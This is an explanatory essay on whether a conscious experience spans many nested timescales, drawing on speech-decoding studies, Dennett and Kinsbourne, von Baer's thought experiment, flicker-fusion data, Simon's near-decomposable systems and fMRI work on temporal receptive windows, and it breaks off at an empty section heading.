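# Consciousness as a view across many scales, and how the timescales of perceived objects nest

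## What it would mean for consciousness to be a view across scales

Consciousness here means experience, such as tasting coffee or hearing a door slam, which most people suppose objects like doors don't have. Philosophers call it *phenomenal consciousness*, meaning the properties of an experience that make up what it is like for a subject to have it. Most research on it asks which brain processes bring it about. A less common question is about its form, specifically what range of sizes and durations a single experience covers. Some theorists hold that an experience takes in information from several sizes and durations at once, from a single point of view, and that the small, fast things in it appear as parts of the large, slow ones. *Multiscale viewpoint* is a summary name for that idea, not any one author's term.

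Hearing someone talk is the easiest example. *Early recognition of speech* gives typical lengths of about 50 milliseconds for a single consonant or vowel, 200 milliseconds for a syllable, 500 milliseconds for a phrase, and 2 seconds for a breath group, which is the speech between two breaths. Most words fall between a syllable and a phrase in length. Listeners in *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain* (Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues, 2025) heard audiobooks in which the average word lasted 293 milliseconds. A conversation lasts minutes. The *timescale* of a thing or process is the typical duration over which it changes, and the timescale of a ten-minute talk is about twelve thousand times that of a consonant. The shorter units are parts of the longer ones, a relation called *nesting*.

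When a listener reaches the end of "the cat knocked the vase off the shelf", the sound of "cat" is long gone, because speech persists in its raw auditory form for only about 100 milliseconds. Yet the listener seems to hear "shelf" as the last word of a sentence that began with the cat, and perhaps as part of another complaint in a long conversation about the cat.

### Three claims in one

That description bundles together three claims.

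One is *co-presence*, meaning that the experience includes information from several scales at once. The alternative is that the listener switches between the lisp, the argument and the general course of the evening, quickly enough not to notice the gaps. The known limits of attention make this a serious possibility.

Another is that a *single subject* perceives all of it. Suppose a phonetician in one room transcribes every consonant of a meeting without understanding the words, while a secretary in another room writes the official record from a summary delivered every five minutes. Together they cover every scale from 50 milliseconds to an hour, but neither has a view across scales.

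In *experienced nesting*, the short items also appear as parts of the long ones. A listener may hear a refrigerator humming throughout a sentence, but the hum isn't part of the sentence. Listening to an unfamiliar language is a harder case, because the listener hears syllables and a stretch of talk but not words inside clauses. The parts also have to be in the right arrangement. "Pets" and "pest" contain the same speech sounds, as Gwilliams, King and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, but listeners hear them as different words.

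Experienced nesting seems to require the other two, since a consonant can hardly appear as part of a word that is absent or that only someone else is hearing. The other two can occur without experienced nesting, as in the refrigerator example.

All of these are claims about phenomenal consciousness, which experimenters mostly study through what people can report. But reportability belongs to *access consciousness*, the availability of a content for reasoning, report and the control of action. In *An integrative, multiscale view on neural theories of consciousness*, Storm, Klink and colleagues (2024) follow the philosopher Ned Block in distinguishing the two, and add that an item can belong to either without necessarily belonging to the other. If a listener can answer questions about a consonant, a word and the topic of conversation, then access spans those scales. That the experience spans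 them too is a further claim. Some researchers doubt that the two claims differ. Proponents of global workspace theory, which holds that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, typically don't treat phenomenal consciousness as distinct from access.

### The sound, the brain process and the experience

A spoken consonant and the brain process that represents it have different durations, and the experience of hearing the consonant may have a third. Measurements so far give little support for inferring one of these durations from another.

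In the 2022 study, Gwilliams and colleagues recorded the magnetic fields around the heads of 21 people who listened to two hours of stories. They then trained decoders to recover the features of each speech sound from the recordings, such as where in the mouth it is made and whether the vocal cords vibrate. The average speech sound lasted 78 milliseconds, but its features stayed decodable for around 300, so the brain's activity at any instant carried traces of at least three successive sounds. The pattern carrying each sound kept changing, which kept the sounds distinct. A decoder trained on the pattern at one moment worked for only about 80 milliseconds. The researchers could also reconstruct from the patterns how long ago a sound had begun (the correlation with the true figure was 0.87), so the patterns preserve the order of the sounds as well as their identity. The effects are tiny, with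 decoding accuracy of 51–52% where guessing gives 50%, and they are statistically reliable only because each person heard some 50,000 speech sounds. The researchers also acknowledge that the brain may not use everything a decoder can extract from it.

The 2025 study, which partly reuses those recordings, covered 54 features in six levels, from speech sounds up to grammar and meaning. Features at higher levels generally stayed decodable for longer, and all six levels were decodable at once from 40 milliseconds before the end of a word to 230 after it. Gwilliams and colleagues describe these time windows as nested, with each level's window generally falling inside the next one's. A proponent of the multiscale view would hope to find this in a brain, but the study's own figures fit the description only roughly. The form of a word was decodable until 550 milliseconds after its end, while the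 next level up, which covers its grammatical class, was decodable only until 200.

Even a perfect fit would show only nesting in time, with one decoding window opening later and closing sooner than another. That wouldn't make the inner process part of the outer one in the way a syllable is part of a word, let alone mean that anyone hears it as a part. The researchers also say they can't use the decoders to distinguish ongoing processing from a lingering resonance that has no function.

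The auditory cortex seems to combine sound over a roughly fixed span of time, even though speech units vary a great deal in length. In an account from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Mesgarani, a senior author of a study of this question, says that it "operates on a fixed, internal timescale, independent of the sound's structure". Higher regions then have to work out the linguistic units. The preprint's title, *Temporal integration in human auditory cortex is predominantly yoked to absolute time*, is worded slightly less strongly. The finding is compatible with longer windows for grammar and meaning, provided those belong to the higher regions.

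Sleep offers an example of the gap between brain process and experience. Wilf, Ramot and colleagues (2016), in *Diminished Auditory Responses during NREM Sleep*, scanned ten people awake and asleep while playing them scrambled sounds, meaningless sentences and comprehensible ones. Outside the dream-rich REM stage, sleep weakened the brain's responses progressively along the hierarchy of language processing, most of all at the higher levels. Some of the processing at shorter timescales evidently continues in a person who is hearing little or nothing of what the speaker says. Ten sleepers who can't report at the time are weak evidence about experience, but the example is enough to show why one shouldn't treat the duration of a neural response as the duration of an experience.

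### When something is represented, and when it seems to happen

*Time and the observer*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne (1992), gives the best-known argument for distinguishing brain time from experienced time. It starts from the fact that for most purposes an observer occupies a point. You see distant fireworks before you hear them because light reaches that point sooner. This reasoning fails inside the head. Sound travels slowly through the air, but the brain takes longer to process sights than sounds, by some 30 to 40 milliseconds judging by how fast people press a button. The two delays cancel for events about ten metres away. But the button press is an arbitrary place to measure arrival. A different signal may reach some other place in the brain first, and there is no one place where everything arrives. The observer's point of view is therefore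 "smeared" in space and, because neurons are slow, in time as well, by up to several hundred milliseconds.

Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that the order in which things seem to happen depends on the content of the brain's signals, which can represent one order even if the signals arrive in another. They illustrate this with the British Empire before the telegraph. A treaty is signed in Belgium on day 1, and the two sides fight a needless battle at New Orleans on day 15. News of the battle reaches the commander in Calcutta on day 35 and news of the treaty on day 40, but he still gets the order right because the letters are dated. The date on a letter is the *time represented*, and the day it arrives is the *time of representing*. Neurons can't date their signals this way, so Dennett and Kinsbourne suggest that the brain might work more like a film editor, who slides the soundtrack along the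 picture until the two fit and can finish scene three before scene two.

Two illusions illustrate the gap. In colour phi, Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau flashed a red spot and then, 200 milliseconds later, a green spot nearby. People reported one spot that moved across and turned green about halfway. The change of colour seems to come before the spot reaches the second position, yet the brain can't have produced it until the green light had arrived. In the "cutaneous rabbit", a machine delivers five taps at the wrist, two near the elbow and three on the upper arm, and the person feels evenly spaced hops up the arm, as if from a small animal. Even the second tap seems to fall beyond the wrist. Without the later taps, people feel all five at the wrist.

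One explanation of colour phi is that the brain delays the experience until it has edited it. Another is that the person first sees two separate flashes, and the brain rewrites the memory a moment later. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that both explanations fit every report and measurement anyone could make, and that no further fact makes one right and the other wrong. On their view, consciousness consists of many partial versions under constant revision, with no final, official stream.

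Brain activity need not last as long as the duration it represents, so a brain can represent a sentence as lasting two seconds without taking two seconds to do so. "Together", in the multiscale view's claim of co-presence, therefore can't simply mean "in the brain at the same clock time". But the timing of brain activity still matters. Which way a spot seems to move on a cinema screen depends on which frame came first, so the brain has to preserve the real order of the signals until some circuit has judged the direction. People can even tell apart pairs of sounds that differ only in order when the interval is too short for them to say which sound came first. And a representation that arrives too late to guide action is useless, however accurately it dates the event.

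The argument also challenges the idea of a single subject, but less than it may seem to. Dennett and Kinsbourne keep the observer, which they identify with the whole brain, and reject an inner room where the scales could meet. The smear they describe lasts about as long as a word. Within that span it may be indeterminate what a listener experienced when, but over a conversation "heard" and "not yet heard" apply as usual. (How long a stretch can seem present at once, the so-called specious present, is a separate question.) Anyone who thinks that phenomenal consciousness includes more than people can report will also resist Dennett and Kinsbourne's last step. On that view, one of the two stories about the red spot is true though no one can find out which, and neither illusion settles the dispute.

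### Levels of a brain and scales of an experience

The word "multiscale" in the title of Storm and colleagues' paper can mislead, because it refers to the sizes of brain structures. They compare five neural theories of consciousness and argue that these are less opposed than they look, partly because each concentrates on a different level, from cells and parts of cells to local circuits to communication between whole areas. Dendritic integration theory, for example, is about large cells in a deep layer of the cortex. These cells receive sensory signals near their base and feedback from the rest of the brain at their far end, and they couple the two during waking. Global workspace theory is about long-range connections between areas. Storm and colleagues think the coupling inside the cell is probably a condition for the large-scale activity, so one mechanism might extend from a dendrite to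 the whole cortex.

Even if that's right, nothing follows about how many scales the experience has. Someone listening to a steady tone with their eyes shut uses dendrites, circuits and long-range connections, just as someone following an argument does, but the tone has hardly any nested structure to hear. Neither person hears the dendrites. Many things have parts at many scales, including rivers. The cerebellum has cells, circuits and large-scale anatomy too, yet proponents of two of the five theories expressly leave it out of the machinery of consciousness.

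More generally, Storm and colleagues question why the mechanisms in any of the five theories would give rise to consciousness at all. Nearly every theory includes feedback between brain areas, which they say may be necessary for consciousness but is unlikely to be sufficient. A defender of the multiscale view faces the same question and must also explain why experience should have this particular form. Of the five theories, neurorepresentationalism comes closest to addressing form, because it at least makes a claim about what experience contains. Its proponents describe experience as a survey of one's situation through all the senses, and count spatial extent and "temporal depth" among its features.

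### Information and coarse-graining

Information, in Claude Shannon's sense, measures how much an outcome narrows down the possibilities. An outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so learning which of eight equally likely words someone said gives you 3 bits. A hard disk can store a whole conversation as information in this sense without hearing any of it, because the definition requires neither meaning nor a subject.

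*Coarse-graining* is describing a system by fewer, larger or slower states and ignoring the differences within each. For example, if four speakers each record "cat" and "cap" separately, there are eight recordings. If all eight are equally likely, identifying one takes 3 bits. A description that gives only the word carries 1 bit and loses the 2 bits about who was speaking. Averaging the loudness of speech over a couple of seconds is coarse-graining in time, which keeps the difference between a murmur and a shout but loses the words.

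Defining the multiscale viewpoint by quantity of information runs into a problem. If the recording already determines which word was spoken, a view that holds both the word and a complete description of the recording contains no more Shannon information than the description alone. Whatever the larger scale contributes must lie in how the information is organised, so that it is available *as* a word or *as* a sentence. An actual listener is in a different position, because the fine detail fades within a fraction of a second and often only the coarse description remains.

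### Four questions for each case

Accounts of objects, brain experiments, theories and machines can all be relevant to the multiscale viewpoint, but to different parts of it. Four questions help distinguish them.

1. **Which scales are involved?** An answer should give durations or sizes, and should make clear whether they belong to the thing perceived, to the process that represents it or to the experience.
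2. **How are the scales related?** Short items may be parts of long ones, like syllables in words, or may merely occur at the same time, like the refrigerator and the sentence. Or the slow description may be a coarse-graining of the fast one.
3. **Is there one subject?** A system can handle many scales in separate components, as the phonetician and the secretary do, with no single perceiver of the whole.
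4. **What information is lost?** A listener who remembers the point of a story and none of its wording has kept something from the largest scale, and it takes a separate test to show whether the wording was ever part of the same experience.

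## How objects and events nest in time, and what a faster or slower observer would see

Syllables are parts of words and days are parts of years, whether or not anyone notices. So the simplest explanation of why we experience things as nested would be that perception copies this arrangement from the world. But observers can copy only what they can detect, which depends on how fast they perceive and how long they live.

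### Fast and slow observers

The embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer explored this in a lecture to the new Russian Entomological Society in October 1860, and reprinted it in *Reden gehalten in wissenschaftlichen Versammlungen* ("Speeches given at scientific meetings"). He argued that living things never stand still and only seem to because people measure nature with too small a unit, the time a person needs to become conscious of a sense impression. He put this at about a sixth of a second, or a tenth at the least, which gives a person six to ten moments of experience per second.

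If people perceived, lived and died a thousand times faster while the rest of nature stayed the same, they would live for 29 days and could watch a bullet fly past. Someone born at new moon would see the moon grow, shrink and vanish, and might conclude in old age that it had gone for good. He would know of winter only from old books, and would probably find them as hard to believe as von Baer's contemporaries found the ice ages.

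Another thousandfold reduction shortens a life to about 40 minutes. Grass, flowers and animals would now all look unchangeable. A galloping horse would cover about 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre in one moment, so these people could only infer that an animal had moved, as we infer that the stars have. A philosopher among them, born at six on a summer evening, would watch the sun sink and predict the end of the world.

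People a thousand times slower than us would experience a year as we experience eight and three-quarter hours. They would see plants grow, but a mushroom would appear as suddenly as the jet of a fountain being turned on. Day would last a minute and night half a minute. If they were another thousand times slower, a single perception would take nearly two days, and a year would contain only 189 of them. The sun would look like a glowing arc that rises and sinks with the seasons, and snow would lie for ten of their heartbeats.

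| Speed compared with ours | Lifespan | One moment | Comes into view | Drops out of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 times faster | 40 minutes | 0.17 microseconds | vibrations too fast for our ears | day and night, the movements of animals |
| 1,000 times faster | 29 days | 0.17 milliseconds | a bullet in flight | the seasons |
| The same | 80 years | 0.17 seconds | animals moving, the seasons | a bullet in flight, plants in the act of growing |
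| 1,000 times slower | 80,000 years | 2.8 minutes | plants in the act of growing | the sprouting of a mushroom |
| 1,000,000 times slower | 80 million years | 46 hours | a year as one brief event | day and night, the sun as a disc |

Von Baer's own example is evidence against his conclusion that slower observers come nearer the truth. He reasoned that nature has unlimited time to work in, so no unit can be too large for it. But the slowest observers in his example take the sun for a ring of fire, and he doubts that they would ever find out it was a ball. They see the seasons rush by but can no longer perceive the day, which is just as real.

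The thought experiment also keeps the number of moments in a life fixed. Lifespan and moment change in the same proportion, so all five observers get roughly 15 billion moments each. Von Baer therefore shifts the range of timescales up or down without widening it, whereas the multiscale view is a claim about how wide a range one experience covers. A lifetime isn't one experience. The old man who mourns the moon, for example, remembers its waning but doesn't see it happen.

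### Measuring the moment in animals

Von Baer suspected that real animals differ in this way too, and that their pulse is a clue to the difference. A rabbit's heart beats twice as fast as a human's and a cow's almost half as fast, so he reasoned that a rabbit should experience more in an hour than a cow does. He had no measurements of perception to support this.

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll, writing in the 1930s, put the human moment at one eighteenth of a second. *Time-plans of the organisms*, a study of his work, defines a moment in his sense as the length of time within which an animal can notice no movement. He relied on two experiments for the moments of fish and snails, which the philosopher Alexey Alyushin quotes at length in *Time Scales of Observation and Ontological Levels of Reality* (2010).

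In one experiment, fighting fish were trained to snap at food when a grey disc turned behind it. If the disc had black and white sectors and turned slowly, a fish that approached the food got a light shock. The experimenters then sped up the black-and-white disc. Once the black sectors followed each other within a fiftieth of a second, the fish snapped as if the disc were grey. In the other experiment, a snail crawled on a rubber ball floating in water while a bracket held its shell in place. If a stick tapped its foot one to three times a second, the snail turned away. At four or more taps a second, it began to climb onto the stick, as if the stick were still. Uexküll inferred that a snail has three or four moments per second.

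Researchers now mostly use flicker to measure how fast an animal sees. The *critical flicker fusion frequency* is the lowest frequency at which an animal perceives a flashing light as constant. It rises with the brightness of the light, so Healy and colleagues, in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, compared vertebrates by the highest value each species reaches. According to *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds*, their study found that the threshold correlates with body weight, metabolic rate and the light levels an animal lives in, with no significant contribution from ancestry. In general, small animals with a fast metabolism resolve faster flicker, which supports von Baer's hunch.

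The systematic review *A flashing light may not be that flashy* gives a range from 0.57 flashes per second, in a snail, to between 300 and 500, in the beetle *Melanophila acuminata*. The review treats these as solid limits for the animal kingdom because nobody has challenged them for nearly twenty years. That is a weak reason, because the beetle's figure comes from its pit organ rather than its eyes, the people who measured it called it inaccurate, and the same review finds wide gaps in the data for amphibians and arachnids. Even if the figures are right, the whole range is less than a thousandfold, which is smaller than one of von Baer's steps.

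Differences of this size still change what an observer sees. An electric lamp that looks steady to a person can look like a series of flashes to an animal with a higher threshold. *Potential Biological and Ecological Effects of Flickering Artificial Light* lists reported effects on honeybees, houseflies and starlings.

But a flicker threshold isn't quite the same as a moment. People in bright light can see flicker up to about 60 flashes a second, which would make the human moment a sixtieth of a second. Uexküll's figure is three times longer and von Baer's ten times. The three methods evidently measure different things, and there's no obvious reason to treat any one result as the length of a human moment. The snail figures are harder still to compare. Uexküll's value comes from taps on the foot, so it concerns touch, although Alyushin lists it among speeds of vision. The review's snail, a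 different species tested with a light, was about seven times slower.

The tests establish only that an animal with a short moment can tell apart events that a person can't, not that the world seems slow to the animal. Uexküll thought that fish see movement as if in slow-motion film, and *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* comes with a video of two flies chasing each other, slowed down to suggest how a flycatcher might see them. A high-speed camera records more frames per second than an ordinary one, but the film looks slow only when someone plays it back at the ordinary rate. We don't know whether anything in a flycatcher corresponds to this playback.

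### Whether one number fixes an observer's timescale

Alyushin builds a general theory on the perceptual moment, which he calls a *frame*. He takes the idea from the neuroscientist Francisco Varela, who held that each act of perception depends on a large set of neurons firing in synchrony for a short time. A creature perceives change only from one frame to the next, not within a frame. Alyushin sets the frame at 0.01 seconds for a bee, 0.02 for a fish, 0.1 for a human and 0.25 for a snail. He claims that the length of the frame alone fixes the timescale on which a creature perceives, so we can work out how the world would look on another timescale by changing that number.

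An observer with a frame of one year would see the earth as an ellipse around the sun. With a frame of five years, an observer outside the solar system would see it as a corkscrew with five turns. In general, changes on the observer's own scale appear as events, and anything much slower or much faster appears as a state. A season is a state to a butterfly, which doesn't live to see it end. The vibrations of light are also a state to us, which we see as a colour.

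One of his examples is partly wrong. He says that a stick swinging back and forth four times a second would look stationary to a snail, because it moves too fast, and to a bee, because it moves too slowly. He may be right about the snail. But the bee's frames last 0.01 seconds, so it gets 25 of them for every swing. A human, whose frames last 0.1 seconds, gets 25 from a movement that takes two and a half seconds, such as the slow swing of a gate, and people have no trouble seeing that. Short frames let an observer see fast things and don't, by themselves, hide slow ones. An observer misses slow changes when they last longer than whatever holds successive frames together.

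Alyushin comes close to this himself in discussing psilocybin, the active substance in certain mushrooms. Users often report that time almost stopped, and he would like to explain this by shorter frames, which pack more perceptions into each second. But when Wittmann and colleagues gave people psilocybin in 2007, the volunteers had trouble reproducing intervals longer than 3 seconds and tapping along to beats more than 2 seconds apart, while they did normally on shorter ones. If the drug shortened a frame of 0.1 seconds, they should have had trouble with the short intervals too. Alyushin concedes that the effect seems to have more to do with short-term memory, and he combines the two explanations.

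So describing an observer takes at least two numbers, the shortest difference it can detect and the longest stretch of time it can hold together. His remarks on music support this. If you stretch a five-minute piece to half an hour, the listener's frames don't change and you still hear every note, but the notes are too far apart to hear as a melody. For the multiscale view, the ratio between the two numbers matters more than either alone, because it limits how much nesting one experience can contain.

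### Why there is anything slow to see

This doesn't explain why the world contains slow things made of fast ones. We can imagine a world in which everything affects everything else equally and any disturbance spreads everywhere at once. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon explained in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) why most systems aren't like that.

Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts form groups, with strong interactions within each group and weak but not negligible ones between groups. Over short periods each group behaves almost as if the others didn't exist, while over long periods it depends on them only through their totals or averages. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly well insulated rooms, and cubicles inside the rooms with thin partitions. If the cubicles all start at different temperatures, after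 several hours those in any one room have evened out, though the rooms may still differ widely. After several days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

A smaller version with invented rates shows where the two speeds come from. Compartments 1 and 2 form one pair, and 3 and 4 the other. Heat passes at rate 1 per hour within a pair, and at rate 0.01 between each compartment and each one in the other pair. The temperature of compartment 1 then changes like this:

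dT₁/dt = 1 × (T₂ − T₁) + 0.01 × (T₃ − T₁) + 0.01 × (T₄ − T₁)

The equation for T₂ is the same with 1 and 2 exchanged. Subtract it, and the terms in T₃ and T₄ cancel:

d(T₁ − T₂)/dt = −2.02 × (T₁ − T₂)

The difference within a pair therefore decays at rate 2.02. Its time constant, which is the time it takes to shrink to about 37% of its size, is 1/2.02, or about half an hour. For the slow part, take the average temperature of each pair and call the gap between the two averages D. The exchange within a pair can't change its average, so only the weak links remain:

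dD/dt = −0.04 × D

The temperature difference between the two pairs has a time constant of 25 hours, about fifty times longer than that of the difference within each pair. Suppose the compartments start at 30, 20, 10 and 0 degrees. After two hours they are at about 24.3, 24.1, 5.9 and 5.7. An observer who arrives then needs only one thermometer per pair to predict how the temperatures will change. After a hundred hours all four are within half a degree of 15.

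The one-thermometer description is a good coarse-graining because the fast differences die out before the slow one changes much. Simon finds the same pattern in chemistry, where the bonds inside a molecule are much stronger than the forces between molecules, and the strongly bound parts vibrate faster. He thinks it probably also holds in companies, where people generally believe that higher-ranking executives plan further ahead.

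Simon explains why such systems are common with an example of two imaginary watchmakers. Both build watches of a thousand parts, and each time they add a part, there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of an interruption that makes the unfinished piece fall apart. One builds stable units of ten parts and joins these into larger units. The other puts the whole watch together in one go and takes about four thousand times as long. By the same reasoning, Simon argues, complex things with stable parts have had time to evolve and others mostly haven't.

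He also raises a doubt that applies to any argument from the world to the mind. If some complex systems aren't hierarchical, people may well fail to notice or understand them, and the world may look hierarchical partly for that reason. Simon thinks the hierarchy is at least half real, based on the evolutionary argument.

The psychologist James Gibson accepted nesting but was warier of the word "hierarchy". In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he describes leaves nested in trees, trees in canyons and canyons in mountains. Places are also parts of larger places, often with no sharp edge, and brief events are parts of longer ones. But the levels overlap and shade into one another, so no single unit is right for every description of the environment. The right unit depends on what one wants to describe. Simon's building fits this view, because the cubicle is the unit to use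 in the first hour and the room is the unit to use on the second day. Gibson's warning applies more to theories like Alyushin's, which build everything from one smallest unit.

### Where viewers mark the boundaries

People can say where one event stops and the next begins. The psychologists Jeffrey Zacks and Barbara Tversky showed viewers films of everyday activities, such as making a bed, and had them press a button whenever one meaningful unit ended and another began. Viewers marked either the smallest units that seemed natural or the largest. The instructions didn't say what counts as a unit, yet people press at similar places. *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* uses the same task and describes how researchers measure this agreement. They divide the film into one-second bins, calculate the proportion of viewers who pressed in each bin, and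 correlate each viewer's presses with those proportions.

In a study reported in *IBES*, viewers divided a filmed task involving a notebook into an average of 4.6 coarse units or 12.0 fine ones, and another involving a pump into 6.1 or 18.1. So a coarse unit lasted about as long as three fine ones.

If the fine units are parts of the coarse ones, no fine unit should straddle a coarse boundary. Every coarse boundary should then coincide with a fine one. That won't often happen by accident. In a five-minute film with 18 fine boundaries, a coarse boundary placed at random has a 6% chance of landing in the same second as one of them. Coarse and fine boundaries do in fact line up in time, even when different groups of people mark them, as *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* reports. (The study itself is mainly about brain activity at such boundaries.)

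*Large-scale narrative events in popular cinema* gives some idea of how strong the tendency is. It compares viewers' presses at scene changes with their presses at breaks within scenes in six feature films. Scene changes drew more presses in every film, with an overall effect size of 0.70. If the two sets of counts were normally distributed with equal spread, a randomly chosen scene change would draw more presses than a randomly chosen break within a scene about 69% of the time, so the tendency is clear but has many exceptions. The comparison also favors finding a difference, because a scene change usually brings a new place or time and a sudden change of picture, which may be enough to make people press.

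According to event segmentation theory, the leading account of such results, the alignment arises because viewers follow two timescales at once. A simpler explanation would be that a viewer registers a single stream of boundaries, some strong and some weak. Asked for small units, she presses at all of them, and asked for large units, only at the strong ones. The two sets would line up perfectly, though she had only changed her threshold. This explanation is harder to dismiss because, in the brain-activity study, the boundaries most viewers agreed on were also the ones other people rated as strong. Strength and grain are also difficult to separate, according to the study.

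People also mark only one grain at a time in this task. When separate groups mark the two grains, no single viewer reports both, and the groups differ roughly as the phonetician and the secretary do in the earlier example. The results are good evidence that people can divide an activity into parts and wholes, but little evidence about whether they experience the parts and wholes together while they watch.

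### From nested objects to nested perception

Events often overlap without nesting. An argument that starts over dinner may continue through the washing-up and end in the hall, so neither the argument nor the meal is part of the other. In music, the last note of one phrase can also be the first note of the next. Such cases are a problem for the simple explanation that perception is nested because the world is, which requires the world to be nested throughout. People follow overlapping events without difficulty, and a perceiver who could experience short events only as parts of longer ones would manage everyday life less well than people do.

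It also needs larger things to change more slowly, which isn't always true either. A lightning bolt can be kilometres long and is over in less than a second, while a pebble on a windowsill looks the same for a lifetime. The four compartments show why. If we swap the two rates, heat passes easily between the pairs and hardly at all within them. The differences within a pair still decay at 2.02, but the gap between the pairs now decays at 4, so the larger pattern is the faster one. Slowness comes from weak links, and in most familiar things the weak links happen to run between the larger parts.

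An observer may fail to perceive nesting that really exists. Von Baer's imagined people live for only forty minutes, so they perceive neither the day they live in nor the year that contains it. This would be true even if days nested perfectly within years.

We can also perceive events as nested within a larger event that never took place. A film crew may shoot the two halves of a conversation weeks apart, with each actor talking to an empty chair, but the audience sees the question and its answer as parts of one exchange.

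## What scrambled films and stories show about timescales in the brain

Neuroscientists have cut up continuous films and stories to find out how much of the past affects each region of the brain. A region's *temporal receptive window* is the length of past input that affects its present response. The term is modeled on the *receptive field* in vision research, the part of the visual scene that affects a given neuron. Receptive fields get larger from the first visual areas to later ones, and the neuroscientist Uri Hasson and his colleagues expected temporal receptive windows to lengthen in the same way.

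### Shuffling a silent film

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly, through changes in the blood, with a delay of several seconds. *Neurocinematics* (Hasson, Landesman and colleagues, 2008) describes an early experiment in which five people watched the opening half hour of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* in an fMRI scanner. In about 45% of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, activity rose and fell at similar times in all five. The researchers found no such similarity when people lay in the dark or watched different parts of the film, so the film must have caused it.

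For the scrambling experiment, researchers took two Charlie Chaplin films, removed any soundtrack and marked the editor's cuts. They then made three versions by randomly shuffling single shots (about 4 seconds each), runs of three or four shots (about 12 seconds) or runs of eight to ten shots (about 36 seconds). Viewers saw the original and each shuffled version twice, and the researchers correlated each brain region's activity across the two viewings of the same version.

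If a region responds only to what is currently on the screen, its activity should be much the same both times, whatever the order of the pieces. This was true of primary visual cortex, the main target of signals from the eyes, and MT+, an area sensitive to motion. Other regions responded reliably to the intact film but not to short pieces. The original report, *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex* (2008), gives a window of about 12 seconds for the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, and for the precuneus, on the brain's inner surface. It gives about 36 seconds for the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and for the frontal eye field, which helps to steer the gaze.

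These maps come from fewer than ten viewers. According to slides by Hasson, Rubin and colleagues, eye movements stayed reproducible even when the film ran backwards. This is some evidence that wandering eyes don't explain why brain responses are less repeatable when a film makes no sense. According to the same slides, the temporoparietal junction responded reproducibly only to films with a plot, so its 36-second window may have more to do with following a story than with retaining 36 seconds of pictures.

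### Shuffling a story

Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2011), in *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, repeated the experiment with speech. Fifteen people took part, and each condition used data from eleven of them. They heard a seven-minute true story, recorded at a live storytelling event, and four altered versions of it. One version shuffled the story's 608 words, another its 69 sentences, and a third its 11 paragraphs. The fourth was the recording played backwards.

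This time the researchers compared people with one another. For listener *k*, they calculated

r_k = Σ x_k(t) · m_k(t) / √( Σ x_k(t)² · Σ m_k(t)² )

Here x_k(t) is the activity of a point in that listener's brain at time *t*, and m_k(t) is the average activity of the same point in all the other listeners, each with its own mean subtracted. The sums run over the whole recording. The result is 1 if the two signals rise and fall in proportion, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The average over all listeners measures how reliably the story drives that point in the brain.

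| Region | Least coherent version with reliable responses | Average length of the intact pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Early auditory cortex | Backward speech | none intact |
| Next to it, along the superior temporal gyrus | Shuffled words | 0.7 seconds |
| Posterior superior temporal gyrus | Shuffled sentences | 7.7 seconds |
| Temporoparietal junction, precuneus | Shuffled paragraphs | 38 seconds |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | Whole story | 7 minutes |

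The last column is not a list of windows. In the precuneus, shuffled sentences weren't enough but shuffled paragraphs were, so its window could be anywhere between about 8 and 38 seconds. In the Chaplin films, 12-second pieces were enough. A single window of about 10 seconds for both films and stories would fit both results, although Lerner and colleagues put the precuneus's window at around 30 seconds.

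Everyone hears the same shuffled story in the same order, so a region with a long window could still respond reliably to it. A region that averaged the loudness of the last thirty seconds, for example, would show much the same activity in every listener whether or not the story was shuffled, and the test would class its window as short. An unreliable response therefore indicates that the region's activity follows the story only when the story makes sense over a long enough stretch, which is more than dependence on the past.

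Lerner and colleagues used another test that would identify the averaging region. They cut up the brain activity recorded during the shuffled story, put the pieces back in the original order, and compared the result with activity during the intact story. A match means that the region responds to a piece of the story the same way regardless of what came before it. In early auditory cortex everything matched, even the activity from the backward story once it was reversed. The reordered sentences matched in the posterior superior temporal gyrus, only the reordered paragraphs matched in the temporoparietal junction, and nothing matched in the medial prefrontal cortex.

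The matches are more informative than the mismatches. If a region's activity during shuffled sentences has little to do with the story, reordering that activity cannot produce a match, so the mismatch adds nothing to the result of the reliability test. The researchers also had to leave out sentences shorter than 6 seconds, 46% of the total, because fMRI blurs them together.

### What the regions do when the story makes no sense

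Regions with long windows stay active even when the input makes no sense. In both experiments their responses stayed about the same size, and only the timing stopped following the film or the story. In *The Arrow of Time*, a commentary on the film experiment, Carvalho and Kriegeskorte (2008) point out that activity was sometimes even higher when the film ran backwards, perhaps because viewers were trying harder to understand it. They suggest that higher regions engage with the outside world only some of the time, and continue with their own activity in between.

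They also ask what a region with a long window is responding to. It might respond to a thirty-second sequence as a whole, such as a man stealing a wallet, escaping and getting caught. Or it might detect something brief, such as a slap, and go on signalling for thirty seconds that a slap has recently occurred. This difference matters for the multiscale view because in the slap example the brain holds a short item for a long time and needn't represent anything long. Scrambling doesn't easily separate the two possibilities.

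The general pattern holds up under a different analysis. *A versatile software package for inter-subject correlation based analyses of fMRI* describes data from twelve people who watched 36 minutes of the film *Crash*. The researchers split the brain signal into fast and slow fluctuations instead of cutting up the film. Activity was correlated across viewers at every speed in visual cortex, at all but the fastest in temporal areas, and only at the two slowest in frontal cortex. More recently, *Beyond the canonical HRF* found an ordered series of delays in two of three animated films, with visual networks peaking early. This is weaker support, because a region can respond late without having a long window.

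### How long a region's own activity lasts

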